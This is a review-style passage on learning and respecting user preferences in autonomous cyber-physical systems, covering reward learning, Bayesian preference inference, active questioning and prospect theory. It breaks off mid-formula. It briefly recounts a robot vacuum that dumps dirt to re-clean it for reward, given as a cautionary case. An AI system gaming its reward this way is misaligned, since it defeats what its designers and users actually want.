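# Aligning Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems with Uncertain User Inputs and Preferences

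## Cyber-physical systems, user inputs and preferences

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and controls a physical process through feedback. Self-driving cars, robots, exoskeletons, drones and insulin pumps are examples. *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), from the US standards agency NIST, describes these systems as engineered networks of interacting physical and computational parts, and lists health care, traffic management, manufacturing and energy among their uses. NIST's glossary entry *cyber physical systems* includes a definition that counts humans among the components. That definition fits any machine with a user, because the person who rides in the car or wears the pump reacts to what the machine does, and the reaction changes what the machine does next.

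*Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a November 2026 literature survey by Khan, Beena and colleagues, divides the feedback loop in these systems into five layers: perception, communication, computation, control and actuation. Sensors gather readings, a network carries them, software estimates the state of the world, a controller picks a response, and motors or valves carry it out. The action changes what the sensors measure, so the loop starts again. In one of the survey's examples, a quadcopter must hold an altitude of 10 metres. Its barometer readings fluctuate and gusts push it about, so the controller keeps comparing the estimated height with the desired one and adjusting the throttle. Automated insulin delivery runs the same kind of loop inside a human body, with a glucose sensor, a control algorithm and a pump, as *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* explains.

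*Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pinto, 2023) describes how a traditional control system accepts a finite set of well-defined commands through switches and numerical settings. The user understands the goal, makes the plan and gives the low-level commands, so preferences are mostly left to the user. In an autonomous system, the machine does the planning. The set of goals becomes open-ended and hard to bound at design time, plans reach further into the future, and designers write cost functions to encode preferences, such as which choices count as safer or more ethical. A self-driving car, for example, needs some way to rank an early arrival against a smooth ride.

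A user input is anything the user gives the system, such as a command, a steering movement, a correction, a demonstration, an answer or a setting. A preference is how the user ranks possible behaviours or outcomes, whether or not the user has stated it. Inputs provide evidence about preferences, but that evidence is often poor.

### Why a wrong guess costs more in the physical world

A person can read a chatbot's bad answer and ignore it, but a cyber-physical system leaves little or no time to do this before it acts. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, point out that purely virtual systems can also misinterpret goals but do not directly cause physical harm, whereas a robot can hit, cut or bump into people. They list misspecified goals and a lack of semantic understanding among the causes of accidental harm, and give the example of a humanoid robot that sets a full glass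 of milk on a tilted table.

Speed makes matters worse because a car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres every second, so a rider who would have objected to a manoeuvre may see it only once it is over. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) adds that small perception errors can cascade into unsafe actions, and recommends that a physical agent ask clarifying questions instead of inventing an intent for its user. The difference between physical systems and software is one of degree. An insulin pump cannot take back a dose, but a room that is two degrees too warm is easy to put right, and a program that sends money or deletes files can also do irreversible damage.

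Insulin pumps also provide a real example of misread user input. The US FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error* describes a fault in a phone app that controls an automated insulin system. When a user typed ".2" to request 0.2 units, the app ignored the leading decimal point and displayed 2 units. An entry of ".20" could become 20. The dose could be 10 to 100 times what the user intended, unless they noticed the wrong figure on the calculator or confirmation screen. The FDA put the 2023 recall in its most serious class. The recall covered 28,919 devices, and the agency knew of two injuries and no deaths.

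The iPhone version later had faults too. According to the FDA, the manufacturer warned users in May 2025 that the app could read 0.1 unit as 1 unit on phones that write decimals with a comma. A few months later, the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) covered 174,013 units because a single typed digit could double if the user was holding down the entry field to magnify it. In all of these cases, the user knew what dose to request, and the only problem was communicating it to the system. A car can also misread its rider's input, and it has the harder problem of working out what the rider wants.

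### A car with two routes

Suppose a self-driving car can take its rider to the same place by a fast route or a steady one. The fast route takes 20 minutes nine times in ten and 60 minutes otherwise, averaging 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24 minutes. The steady route always takes 25. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of this example without the figures to show how attitudes to risk change the best choice. Software that minimises average travel time takes the fast route and saves a minute on average. A rider with a free afternoon may be content with that, but a rider whose train leaves in half an hour would give up the minute to avoid a one-in-ten chance of missing it. The car's software has no information about how its rider feels about delay, and it cannot learn this from traffic data.

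The standard way to write such a problem down is a Markov decision process: a model with states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward or cost for each step. In the notation of Ramasubramanian and colleagues it is a list of six things:

M = (S, A, ρ₀, P, c, γ)

S is the set of states, such as the car's position and the time. A is the set of actions, such as turning towards one route or the other. ρ₀ gives the probability of each starting state, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The cost of taking action a in state s is c(s, a). The discount factor γ (0 < γ ≤ 1) makes later costs count for less when it is below 1.

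A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Some papers call it a strategy or a controller. Since the rule may involve chance, the usual notation is a probability:

π(a | s) = the probability of taking action a in state s

Conventional methods look for the policy with the lowest expected total cost, E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)], where the sum is over the steps t of the trip and E is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their true probabilities. Minimizing this cost is the same as maximizing expected utility, where utility is the negative of cost. With cost in minutes and no discounting (γ = 1), the formula gives the 24 and 25 above.

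What the formula leaves open is where the costs come from. A reward function is a function that scores behaviour and so represents a preference; a cost function is its negative. For a trajectory ξ, meaning the whole sequence of states from start to finish, the reward is usually a sum over the states along the way:

R(ξ) = Σₜ r(sₜ)

Behaviour has several aspects, or features, which people care about to different degrees. A weight vector is the set of numbers that says how much each of them counts. If φ₁ to φₖ measure the features of a trajectory, then

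R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖφₖ(ξ)

This form is common in current robotics. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses it for a simulated robot arm that carries a cup of coffee over a cluttered table. The four features are the distance to a laptop, the distance to a person, the height above the table and how upright the cup stays. An owner who worries about the laptop would weight these features differently from one who worries about spills.

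The car example needs only two features: the trip's length in minutes, and a marker that equals 1 if the trip lasts more than half an hour and 0 if not. A relaxed rider might have the weights (−1, 0), under which the fast route scores −24 and the steady route −25. A rider with a train to catch might have (−1, −30), which makes a late arrival as bad as 30 extra minutes. The fast route then scores −24 − 0.1 × 30 = −27, and the steady route still scores −25. The preferred route changes at a lateness weight of −10, where the two tie. The model can capture this difference between riders only if lateness is one of its features. With minutes as the only feature and a negative weight on them, the fast route always wins, so the model can't represent the second rider's preference.

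### Noise, doubt and chance

Three different uncertainties stand between the rider and a good choice of route, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

Noise in the input makes the system register something other than what the user meant, as when a hand slips on the joystick, a thumb lands on the wrong route, or an app loses a decimal point. Doubt about the preference remains when an accurate input doesn't show what the user wants overall. A rider who deliberately taps "steady" today may have a lasting dislike of delay or just a single appointment. Chance in the outcome comes from the world. Even if the software had the rider's exact weights, one trip in ten on the fast route would still take an hour.

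The distinction matters because each kind of uncertainty needs a different remedy. Designers can reduce noise with filters, confirmation screens or repeated inputs. They can reduce doubt about the preference by having the system ask questions and observe the user. None of these methods removes chance, so the system can only choose actions whose risks the user would accept. Confusing the three leads to bad inferences. Suppose a relaxed rider takes the fast route, hits the jam and complains. If the software treats this complaint about bad luck as proof that the rider strongly dislikes delay, it will keep choosing the slow route on later trips.

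Engineers usually divide uncertainty instead into aleatoric uncertainty, which is variability inherent in the world, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and which more data could reduce. Noise and chance are mostly aleatoric, and doubt about the preference is epistemic. The match is imperfect. For example, a traffic model with the wrong probability of a jam combines missing knowledge with chance. The threefold division is therefore more useful when a user is involved, and it also has a natural mathematical form. In the model in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024), the robot observes the person's actions but not their intent, which may change over time. The model has a hidden variable for the intent, a probability distribution over the person's actions given that intent, and separate equations for how the shared environment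 responds.

Spoken commands can also leave a robot unsure what to do. In *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) point out that studies define these three terms in contradictory ways, and they give example commands to show the differences. "Pick up the apple on the table" is ambiguous if there are several apples. "Clean this table thoroughly" is vague because it doesn't specify how clean the table should be. In both cases, the robot is unsure what the user wants. "Pick up the toy car from under the table" is a clear request, but a robot that cannot see under the table faces uncertainty about the room, and the sensible response is to move and look.

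The user's side of the problem gets rather little attention in the survey by Khan and colleagues, which sorted 186 studies from 2015 to 2026 into 16 overlapping categories of uncertainty. Human interaction, which includes preferences, appears in 21 studies (11.3%) and ranks thirteenth, while uncertainty about safety and specifications appears in 89 (47.8%). Not all of the 21 are about what users want. One deals with changing preferences, but another examines how drivers' wandering minds affect braking and takeover in partly automated cars. More studies (44) identify people as a cause of uncertainty than fall into the human-interaction category. The survey drew mainly on software-engineering and cyber-physical journals and conferences, and its list of selected venues has no conference on human-robot interaction. The figures are therefore a fair measure of priorities among engineers who build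 and test such systems, but a much weaker guide to robotics as a whole, where work on preferences is plentiful.

### From choices to preferences

To learn anything about a preference from an input, a system needs an assumption about how the one produces the other. The commonest is the noisily rational model, or Boltzmann model: people choose better options more often, with random errors. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give it in a general form. If the person picks one option from a set, the probability of picking option i is

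P(i) = exp(β·R(i)) / Σⱼ exp(β·R(j))

where R(i) is the expected reward of the behaviour that option i leads to, and the sum runs over all the options j in the set. The options need not be on a menu. When someone switches a robot off, Jeon and colleagues treat the act as a choice between two courses, stopping now or letting the robot carry on, and as evidence that stopping had the higher reward. The cost of this flexibility is that the designer has to guess which options the person had in mind, and may guess wrong.

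The rationality parameter β sets how reliably a person picks the best option. Every option is equally likely at β = 0, and when β is large, the person almost always picks the best one. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that people settle for a choice that is good enough on average, with a lower β for people who accept a larger shortfall from the best option. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard methods treat β as one fixed number for how noisy the feedback is overall.

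With only two options the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. For the two routes it reads

P(steady) = exp(β·R(steady)) / (exp(β·R(steady)) + exp(β·R(fast)))

or, equivalently, 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(R(steady) − R(fast)))). Only the difference in reward matters.

For the rider with the train to catch, the steady route scores −25 and the fast one −27. At β = 0.5, this difference of 2 gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, of choosing the steady route, so the rider picks the less suitable route more than a quarter of the time. At β = 2, the probability of choosing the steady route rises to 98%. If the rider's lateness weight were −12 instead of −30, the routes would differ by only 0.2, and at β = 0.5 the rider would choose the better one just 52%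 of the time. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) identifies this sensitivity to the difference in value as the model's main merit, because people do make more mistakes when two options are close in value, even if the formula misses other features of human choice.

The system can also use the formula to infer what the user wants from the user's choices. It keeps a belief, which is its probability distribution over what the user may want, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each choice. Suppose the car's software starts by giving equal probability to the relaxed rider and the worried rider with the train. At β = 0.5, the relaxed rider would pick the steady route about 38% of the time, so one tap on "steady" raises the probability of the worried rider from 50% to 66%, and three in a row raise it to 88%. These numbers hold only if the rider chooses in the way the formula assumes. If not,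 the software has a misspecified human model, meaning that its assumptions about how people choose are wrong, and it can become confident about a preference that the rider does not have.

### Five views and what divides them

Researchers have proposed five broad ways to bring preferences into a system's behaviour. Many would have the system learn a reward function by inferring its weights from the user's demonstrations, corrections and answers. Others would replace expected utility with cumulative prospect theory so that the system weighs risk as people do. This theory describes how people value gains and losses differently and distort probabilities. Engineers with a background in verification prefer to write preferences as formal requirements and guarantee that the system meets them. A more data-driven approach trains a general policy for everyone and then adapts it to each user. Still others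 think the user should keep a share of control, so that the user's command and the system's own decision jointly determine the action.

These views differ on whether anyone can infer preferences from behaviour at all, which preferences a system should serve when a user's habits, stated wishes and interests conflict with each other or with those of other people, and what the car should do at the fork while the rider's preference is still uncertain.

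## The view that the system should learn a reward function from its user

A rider can quickly pick the steady route without knowing how many minutes of travel a late arrival is worth. Brown (2025), in *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, calls manual reward design highly challenging and error-prone even for domain experts, and notes that demonstrations and preferences are often much easier to obtain.

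Written rewards also fail in ways their designers do not foresee. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recall a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The designer wanted a clean floor, but the robot's best policy under this reward is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

People can provide good evidence of what they want without writing anything. Every route choice, demonstration or tug on a robot's arm is more probable under some reward weights than others, so each one shifts the system's belief. When the system is still uncertain, it can act carefully or ask. Because it learns what the user values instead of copying the user's actions, it can also handle situations the user never demonstrated. Brown concedes that human feedback is ambiguous and noisy, and therefore wants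 systems to track their uncertainty about the user's intent. Researchers disagree about how much behaviour can reveal, even in principle.

### From watching an expert to a shared game

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for the behaviour that maximizes it. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, infers the reward function a person was maximizing from measurements of their behaviour. Early methods assumed that the person acted optimally. Many reward functions usually fit such behaviour (a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour), and the algorithms chose one by a rule of thumb. By 2008, researchers had added prior probabilities and the noisily rational model, which let an algorithm compare the candidate reward functions.

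Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in aligning a robot by having it infer a reward function from a person's behavior. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts the reward function it infers will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the human's reward the robot's fixed objective. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that making coffee efficiently while a robot watches does not teach it very well. A better teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is and let it try, but the standard method does not allow for any of this.

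Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a remedy. It is a game between a human H and a robot R, and it resembles a Markov decision process in which both players act at each step and the next state has probability P(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ). Both players receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where the parameter θ, which can be a weight vector, describes what the human wants. Only the human observes θ, and the robot starts with a prior distribution over it. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although the rules require neither. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot does not need to remember the whole history.

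One of their examples shows how doing a task as well as possible can teach the robot poorly. The human makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each would be worth only 1. The robot knows that such an expert makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5, so it estimates θ as 0.25, the average of those values, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human had made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50, so the human would have given up 0.02 to gain 4.1. Under the optimal policies, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

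Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea in a simulated navigation task with 500 random sets of reward parameters. The simulated expert went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there. A simulated teacher followed a path the researchers had computed to be informative, which visited both good places, and the robot learned more from the teacher than from the expert. No people took part in the experiment, and the optimal policies require the two players to coordinate in advance, which the researchers admit is infeasible with real users.

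A designer must therefore decide how the robot should interpret a user who may or may not be teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in any game with a common payoff, a robot that takes a teaching human's actions literally does better than a robot that expects teaching from a human who is just doing the task. The literal robot is thus the safer choice when the designer doesn't know whether the user will teach.

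### One comparison, step by step

For example, a robot arm might carry coffee across a desk. Each path has two features, the seconds it takes and the seconds the cup spends above the owner's laptop. The weight on total time is −1. The weight on time above the laptop is unknown, and to keep the arithmetic short it can only be 0, −1 or −4, each with a prior probability of one third.

The robot shows its owner two paths. The direct path takes 8 seconds, of which 3 are above the laptop. The detour takes 14 seconds and avoids the laptop. The owner picks the detour. With β = 0.5, the noisily rational model gives these figures:

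| Laptop weight | Reward of direct path | Reward of detour | Probability of picking detour | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | −14 | 4.7% | 33.3% | 4.0% |
| −1 | −11 | −14 | 18.2% | 33.3% | 15.4% |
| −4 | −20 | −14 | 95.3% | 33.3% | 80.6% |

Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the observed choice, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 100%. The priors are equal here, so the bottom row is 0.953 / (0.047 + 0.182 + 0.953) = 0.806.

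The arm can now choose the path with the highest expected reward. Because the reward is linear in the weights, this is the same as planning with the average weights. Before the question, the average laptop weight was −1.67, so the direct path scored −13 and the detour −14, and the arm would have passed over the laptop. After the answer, the average is −3.38 and the direct path scores −18.1, so the arm takes the detour.

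Learning a reward helps when the desk changes. Suppose the laptop now sits near the edge, so the direct path takes 10 seconds, with only 1 of them above the laptop, and the detour takes 15. The direct path scores −13.4 and the detour scores −15, so the arm takes the direct path. A robot that had only learned to copy the detour would take 5 seconds longer.

Real weights vary continuously and there are usually more of them, so the belief can't be written as a simple table. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) represents it with a large sample of weight vectors, drawn in proportion to their probability. It also limits the length of the weight vector to 1, because otherwise the same priorities could appear at many scales.

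### Demonstrations, corrections and stated rewards

The same rule handles other inputs:

P(w | input) ∝ P(input | w) · P(w)

P(w) is the belief before the input, and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Only P(input | w), the probability that a user with weights w would give this input, needs to change for each kind of input.

The noisily rational model also applies to demonstrations, with every trajectory the person could have shown as an option. One demonstration is therefore a choice among a very large number of options and can carry a lot of information. It also takes more physical effort than answering a comparison question. Merker and colleagues compared workload ratings from 12 people who guided a robot by hand with those from 12 others who answered comparison questions. Average physical demand was 31.7 for guiding and 3.8 for answering. The difference in overall workload, 24.2 against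 17.4, was not statistically significant.

A correction lies between a demonstration and a comparison. When the owner pushes the arm away from the laptop, the robot can treat the push as a choice of the new path over the planned one and use the two-option formula. This assumes only that the owner prefers the new path to the planned one. It would be wrong to treat the new path as ideal, because the owner may have steered the arm to something merely acceptable.

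*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) also uses the timing of the person's intervention. If someone watches a robot for several seconds before intervening, its behaviour was presumably getting worse. Wang therefore adds further comparisons that rank each moment before the intervention above the next. The data were 876 corrections from 120 people supervising a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects.

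Comparisons between the corrected and planned paths were particularly good for inferring the person's goal. Comparisons from before the intervention were best for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of about one second. A model that combined both kinds of comparison did well at both tasks, and did about as well on people whose corrections were not in its training data. Assuming that the robot's behaviour improves to a peak before it declines worked less well than assuming a steady decline.

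Wang's results also count against the linear reward. In goal inference with step-by-step comparisons of the two paths, the mismatch with the true goal was 1.57 for a linear function and 0.07 for a small neural network, where 0 is a perfect match. The linear form makes a belief easy to update and explain, but people's judgements of motion may not fit it. The study did not use the learned functions to control a robot, so it is still unknown whether they would reduce the need for later corrections.

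*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She does not anticipate that the robot might meet lava, so her reward function contains no penalty for it. A robot that takes this reward literally may drive straight through the lava.

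Their method assumes that Alice chose weights that work well in the environment she had in mind. If v is the weight vector she wrote and w is the one she really holds, then

P(v | w) ∝ exp(β · w·φ(v))

where φ(v) is the average feature total of a robot that follows v in the environment Alice used for her design. In other words, Alice probably wrote a given v if it leads to behaviour that is good by her true standards. There was no lava in that environment, so the lava feature in φ(v) is zero whatever she wrote. All true weights on lava therefore explain her choice equally well, and the belief about lava stays as broad as it was at the start.

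The exact calculation takes a lot of computation, because it requires solving a planning problem for every reward that Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use approximations. In one, the robot works out how it would behave under Alice's reward in her environment, then updates its belief as if she had demonstrated that behaviour β times. A larger β means more trust in her skill as a designer.

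A broad belief does not make the robot careful by itself. A planner that maximizes expected reward uses only the average weights, so it ignores how uncertain they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weight vectors from the belief and choose the trajectory whose worst score is highest:

ξ* = argmax_ξ min_w w·φ(ξ)

In the coffee arm example, the average-weight planner takes the direct path before the owner has answered any questions. The cautious planner takes the detour around the laptop from the start, because the worst case is −14 for the detour and −20 for the direct path.

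This caution depends on the reference point from which the designer measures the features, because worst-case scores change with it. If the designer measures all features relative to option B, then B scores zero under every weight vector, and the planner picks A only if A beats B under all of them. One candidate for the reference point is the robot's starting state, which makes the robot stay put when it is very unsure. In the researchers' trials, the average behaviour in the training environment worked best. It also helped to take the worst case separately at each step instead of once for the whole trajectory, because the belief is only a sample, and a single sampled weight vector may not capture the worst case for every kind of terrain at once.

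The experiments used a simulated grid world and a simulated designer. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava. Robots that combined inverse reward design with cautious planning entered lava less often than robots that followed the stated reward literally. This held even when the robots had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements of each cell. The task became much harder when a classifier labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target before planning, since it could mistake lava for a target.

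Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. They expect that asking the designer further questions will be the key to solving this. A follow-up paper, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), describes a way to get better evidence at the start. The designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method treats them all as observations of one true reward. This reduced the burden on designers and improved performance.

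### Choosing the next question

Users will answer only so many questions, so the choice of question matters. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a robot should pick the comparison that it expects to change its belief the most. Later work commonly measures this as information gain:

gain = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the second term is the average entropy that would remain after the answer. For the coffee arm, three equally likely weights have an entropy of 1.58 bits. The question about the direct path and the detour has an expected gain of 0.56 bits. A question about two paths that both avoid the laptop has a gain of zero, because the laptop weight doesn't affect the answer. Replacing the detour with a 9-second path that spends 2.5 seconds above the laptop reduces the expected gain to 0.03 bits, because the options are then so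 similar that noise largely determines the answer.

Good pairs are hard to find among all possible trajectories. Earlier methods searched a fixed collection of random trajectories or reused the robot's past behaviour, and might miss the rare cases that would distinguish one preference from another. CRED, developed by Tung and colleagues, constructs the trajectories instead. It draws weight vectors from the current belief, keeps a varied subset, and computes the trajectory that would be best if each vector were the true one. It then shows the user the pair with the largest expected gain.

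CRED also designs the environment where the options appear. If the laptop is far from the arm's route, the owner's choice between two sensible paths can't reveal how much they care about it, but a simulator can move the laptop closer. An outer search therefore varies object positions, road surfaces or wind strength, and runs the inner search for trajectories in each setting.

Tung and colleagues first tested CRED on 10 simulated users in three tasks. The final correlation between the true and learned rewards was 0.998 in a moon-landing game, 0.979 in carrying coffee over a table and 0.906 in delivery by street. A baseline that built its questions around the current best guess levelled off at about 0.6. Accuracy fell or learning slowed when the researchers removed either the environment search or the what-if trajectories. Choosing environments at random usually did worse than searching for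 them. The exception was a variant that used random trajectories in the delivery task. These trajectories did not have to reach the destination, and real users found them harder to judge.

The researchers then recruited 25 real participants, who answered six questions per task with each method. In the table task, the median correlation was 0.97 with CRED, 0.75 with random trajectories in random environments and 0.51 with the best-guess baseline. In the delivery task, the figures were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. All of these differences were significant except the one between CRED and random trajectories in the table task. Participants also found CRED's questions easier to answer. However, the researchers told them what to prefer, such as avoiding electronics or asphalt roads, to have a correct answer for comparison. The study therefore shows that CRED can largely recover an assigned preference from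 six questions, but it does not test whether people can express their own preferences this way.

Merker and colleagues consider what to ask a user who has already given demonstrations. People can attend to only a few things at once, so someone who shows a robot how to carry a mug may keep it upright and away from the laptop but forget about the person at the table. Standard methods start from a belief based on these demonstrations, so their questions must first correct the false impression that distance from the person does not matter. Merker and colleagues' method sorts the features into three groups before the robot asks anything. It keeps the belief about features the user taught well, discards the belief about relevant features the user neglected, and pushes the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the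 information-gain formula selects questions about them. The robot can also tell the user which features to focus on.

With simulated users, the new starting belief improved performance over the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, in a task where the user had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Telling the user where to focus had mixed results in simulation. When the user had neglected one feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers did not show how to balance that feature against the others.

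Merker and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people, who worked towards four set objectives and answered 10 questions per task. The new starting belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned rewards, and combining them helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, but participants did not clearly prefer the explanations, and some wanted to balance the features themselves. The results probably overstate the method's performance somewhat, because the researchers gave the system the correct list of neglected features. A deployed robot would have to infer that list from the demonstrations, and if it wrongly decided that the user had neglected a feature, it would discard good evidence.

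### Letting users state their confidence

The most informative questions are often hard ones, because a robot learns little from a choice whose outcome it can predict. Forcing the user to pick one of two nearly equal options then adds noise. Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell (2025), in *Towards Uncertainty Unification*, let users say how sure they are, on a scale of four levels from "very confident" to "very uncertain". Each level l has its own noise value uₗ, which enters the probability of choosing option 1:

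P(option 1) = Φ((R₁ − R₂) / uₗ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the one in the noisily rational model. If the rewards differ by 1, a noise value of 0.5 gives a probability of 98%, and a value of 5 gives only 58%. A hesitant answer therefore changes the belief much less than a confident one. The method also replaces the linear reward with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can learn curved functions and gives an uncertainty estimate at each point.

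Users may differ in what they mean by "confident" or "uncertain", so each user first goes through a calibration. The system presents 50 pairs of options from a function with known values and records the difference in value between the options when the user chooses each confidence level.

Peng and colleagues simulated users with preferences about room temperature, the importance of different areas of a table, and driving behaviour. The learned reward functions had correlations of 0.995, 0.965 and 0.876 with the true ones. The best results from three earlier methods, none of which used stated confidence, were 0.909, 0.800 and 0.725. The simulated users derived their confidence from the true difference in reward, which is cleaner information than a person would give.

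Eight people then tested the method. In the first test, which used a preset preference function, their average rating of the learned result was 7.2 with calibrated confidence levels, 5.5 with no confidence levels and 5.0 with uncalibrated ones. Uncalibrated levels improved measured accuracy but not users' satisfaction. The participants also used two real robots. One carried coffee across a table and slowed down over areas where it was uncertain, which users described as safer and more natural. For the other, which fetched an apple, Peng and colleagues added a version that asked questions five at a time until its uncertainty had fallen far enough, and the average rating rose from 7.5 to 8.6. These figures are rough because there were only eight participants. The method loses its advantage if users always answer "very confident", and it becomes less accurate if they use the levels inconsistently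 or change their minds partway through.

Stated confidence could be especially useful for devices that people feel on their bodies, since few users can describe a sensation in engineering terms. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026) personalized the vibration of an Xbox controller. Each vibration had four settings: intensity, the balance between two motors, the rhythm of the pulses and the share of each cycle that a pulse fills. Thirteen people compared 40 pairs and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The system chose each pair by information gain, and the comparisons took just under 13 minutes on average. Unlike in the CRED study, nobody told participants what to prefer.

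The learned model correctly predicted 48 of 52 choices (92.3%) in a final test. This result is encouraging but limited, because each person judged only four pairs. One pair contrasted the predicted best vibration with the predicted worst, and another repeated an earlier pair in reverse order. In a better check, participants adjusted the four settings by hand to make their ideal vibration. On average, the model ranked these favourites above 81.2% of all possible vibrations. Participants rated their satisfaction with the system's recommendation at 6.54 out of 7, but the study did not compare the system with another method.

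A hand-held controller is also an easier case than an exoskeleton. Zhang and colleagues assume that preferences stay the same throughout the session, and their model leaves out fatigue, adaptation and the position of the device on the body. Someone learning to walk in an exoskeleton adjusts to it with practice, so the gait that feels best after 40 comparisons may differ from the one that felt best at the start.

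## The view that the system should weigh risk as people do

A learned reward function scores each outcome, but a system also needs a rule for combining the scores of uncertain outcomes. The methods in the previous section mostly use expected utility, the average weighted by true probabilities. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015) argue in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* that a system that serves people should not choose this way, because people do not. Ramasubramanian and colleagues make the same case for cyber-physical systems. Both groups replace the average with cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992 to describe how people choose between gambles.

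A different utility function would not meet the objection. To show why, Prashanth and colleagues apply the Allais paradox, a puzzle in decision theory, to traffic lights. Policy 1 lets 1,000 vehicles through per unit of time for certain. Policy 2 lets through 10,000 with probability 0.1, 1,000 with probability 0.89 and 100 with probability 0.01. People usually prefer Policy 1. Policy 3 lets through 1,000 with probability 0.11 and otherwise 100, while Policy 4 lets through 10,000 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 100. Of these two, people usually prefer Policy 4. If u(x) is the utility of letting x vehicles through, the first preference implies that 0.11·u(1,000) is greater than 0.1·u(10,000) + 0.01·u(100), and the second implies that it is smaller, so no utility function can satisfy both.

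They also argue on practical grounds that CPT offers some protection when the system's probabilities are wrong, because it gives rare events extra weight. Suppose one stock gains $11 for certain and another gains $10,000 with probability 0.001. The first has the higher average gain, but the second would if the probability were 0.002, and a learned model could easily be off by that much. This argument is weaker because CPT adds the same extra weight whether the model is right or wrong, and in this example it favours the gamble at either probability.

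### How the theory scores a gamble

CPT starts from a reference point, the outcome that feels neutral. Anything better is a gain and anything worse is a loss. If x is the difference from the reference point, Tversky and Kahneman's value function is

v(x) = x^0.88 for x ≥ 0

v(x) = −2.25·(−x)^0.88 for x < 0

The numbers are their median estimates. The factor of 2.25 makes a loss count more than twice as much as an equal gain. Rajabi, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, give the example of drivers, who mind being overtaken more than they enjoy overtaking. The exponent of 0.88 makes each further unit count slightly less, which by itself favours caution with gains and gambling with losses.

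People also distort probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function is

w(p) = p^η / (p^η + (1 − p)^η)^(1/η)

with η = 0.61 for gains (w⁺) and 0.69 for losses (w⁻). It raises small probabilities and lowers large ones:

| True probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 18.6% | 17.0% |
| 50% | 42.1% | 45.4% |
| 90% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| 99% | 91.2% | 94.5% |

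The original prospect theory of 1979 applied such a function to each outcome separately, which causes problems when there are many outcomes. Prashanth and colleagues give the example of 20 equally likely outcomes from −10 to 180. Each has a probability of 5%, so a function that raises small probabilities overweights all of them, and the total can exceed any sensible value for the gamble. The theory could then assign a higher value to a gamble that is worse in every respect.

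CPT avoids this by ranking the outcomes and distorting cumulative probabilities:

C = Σᵢ πᵢ·v(xᵢ)

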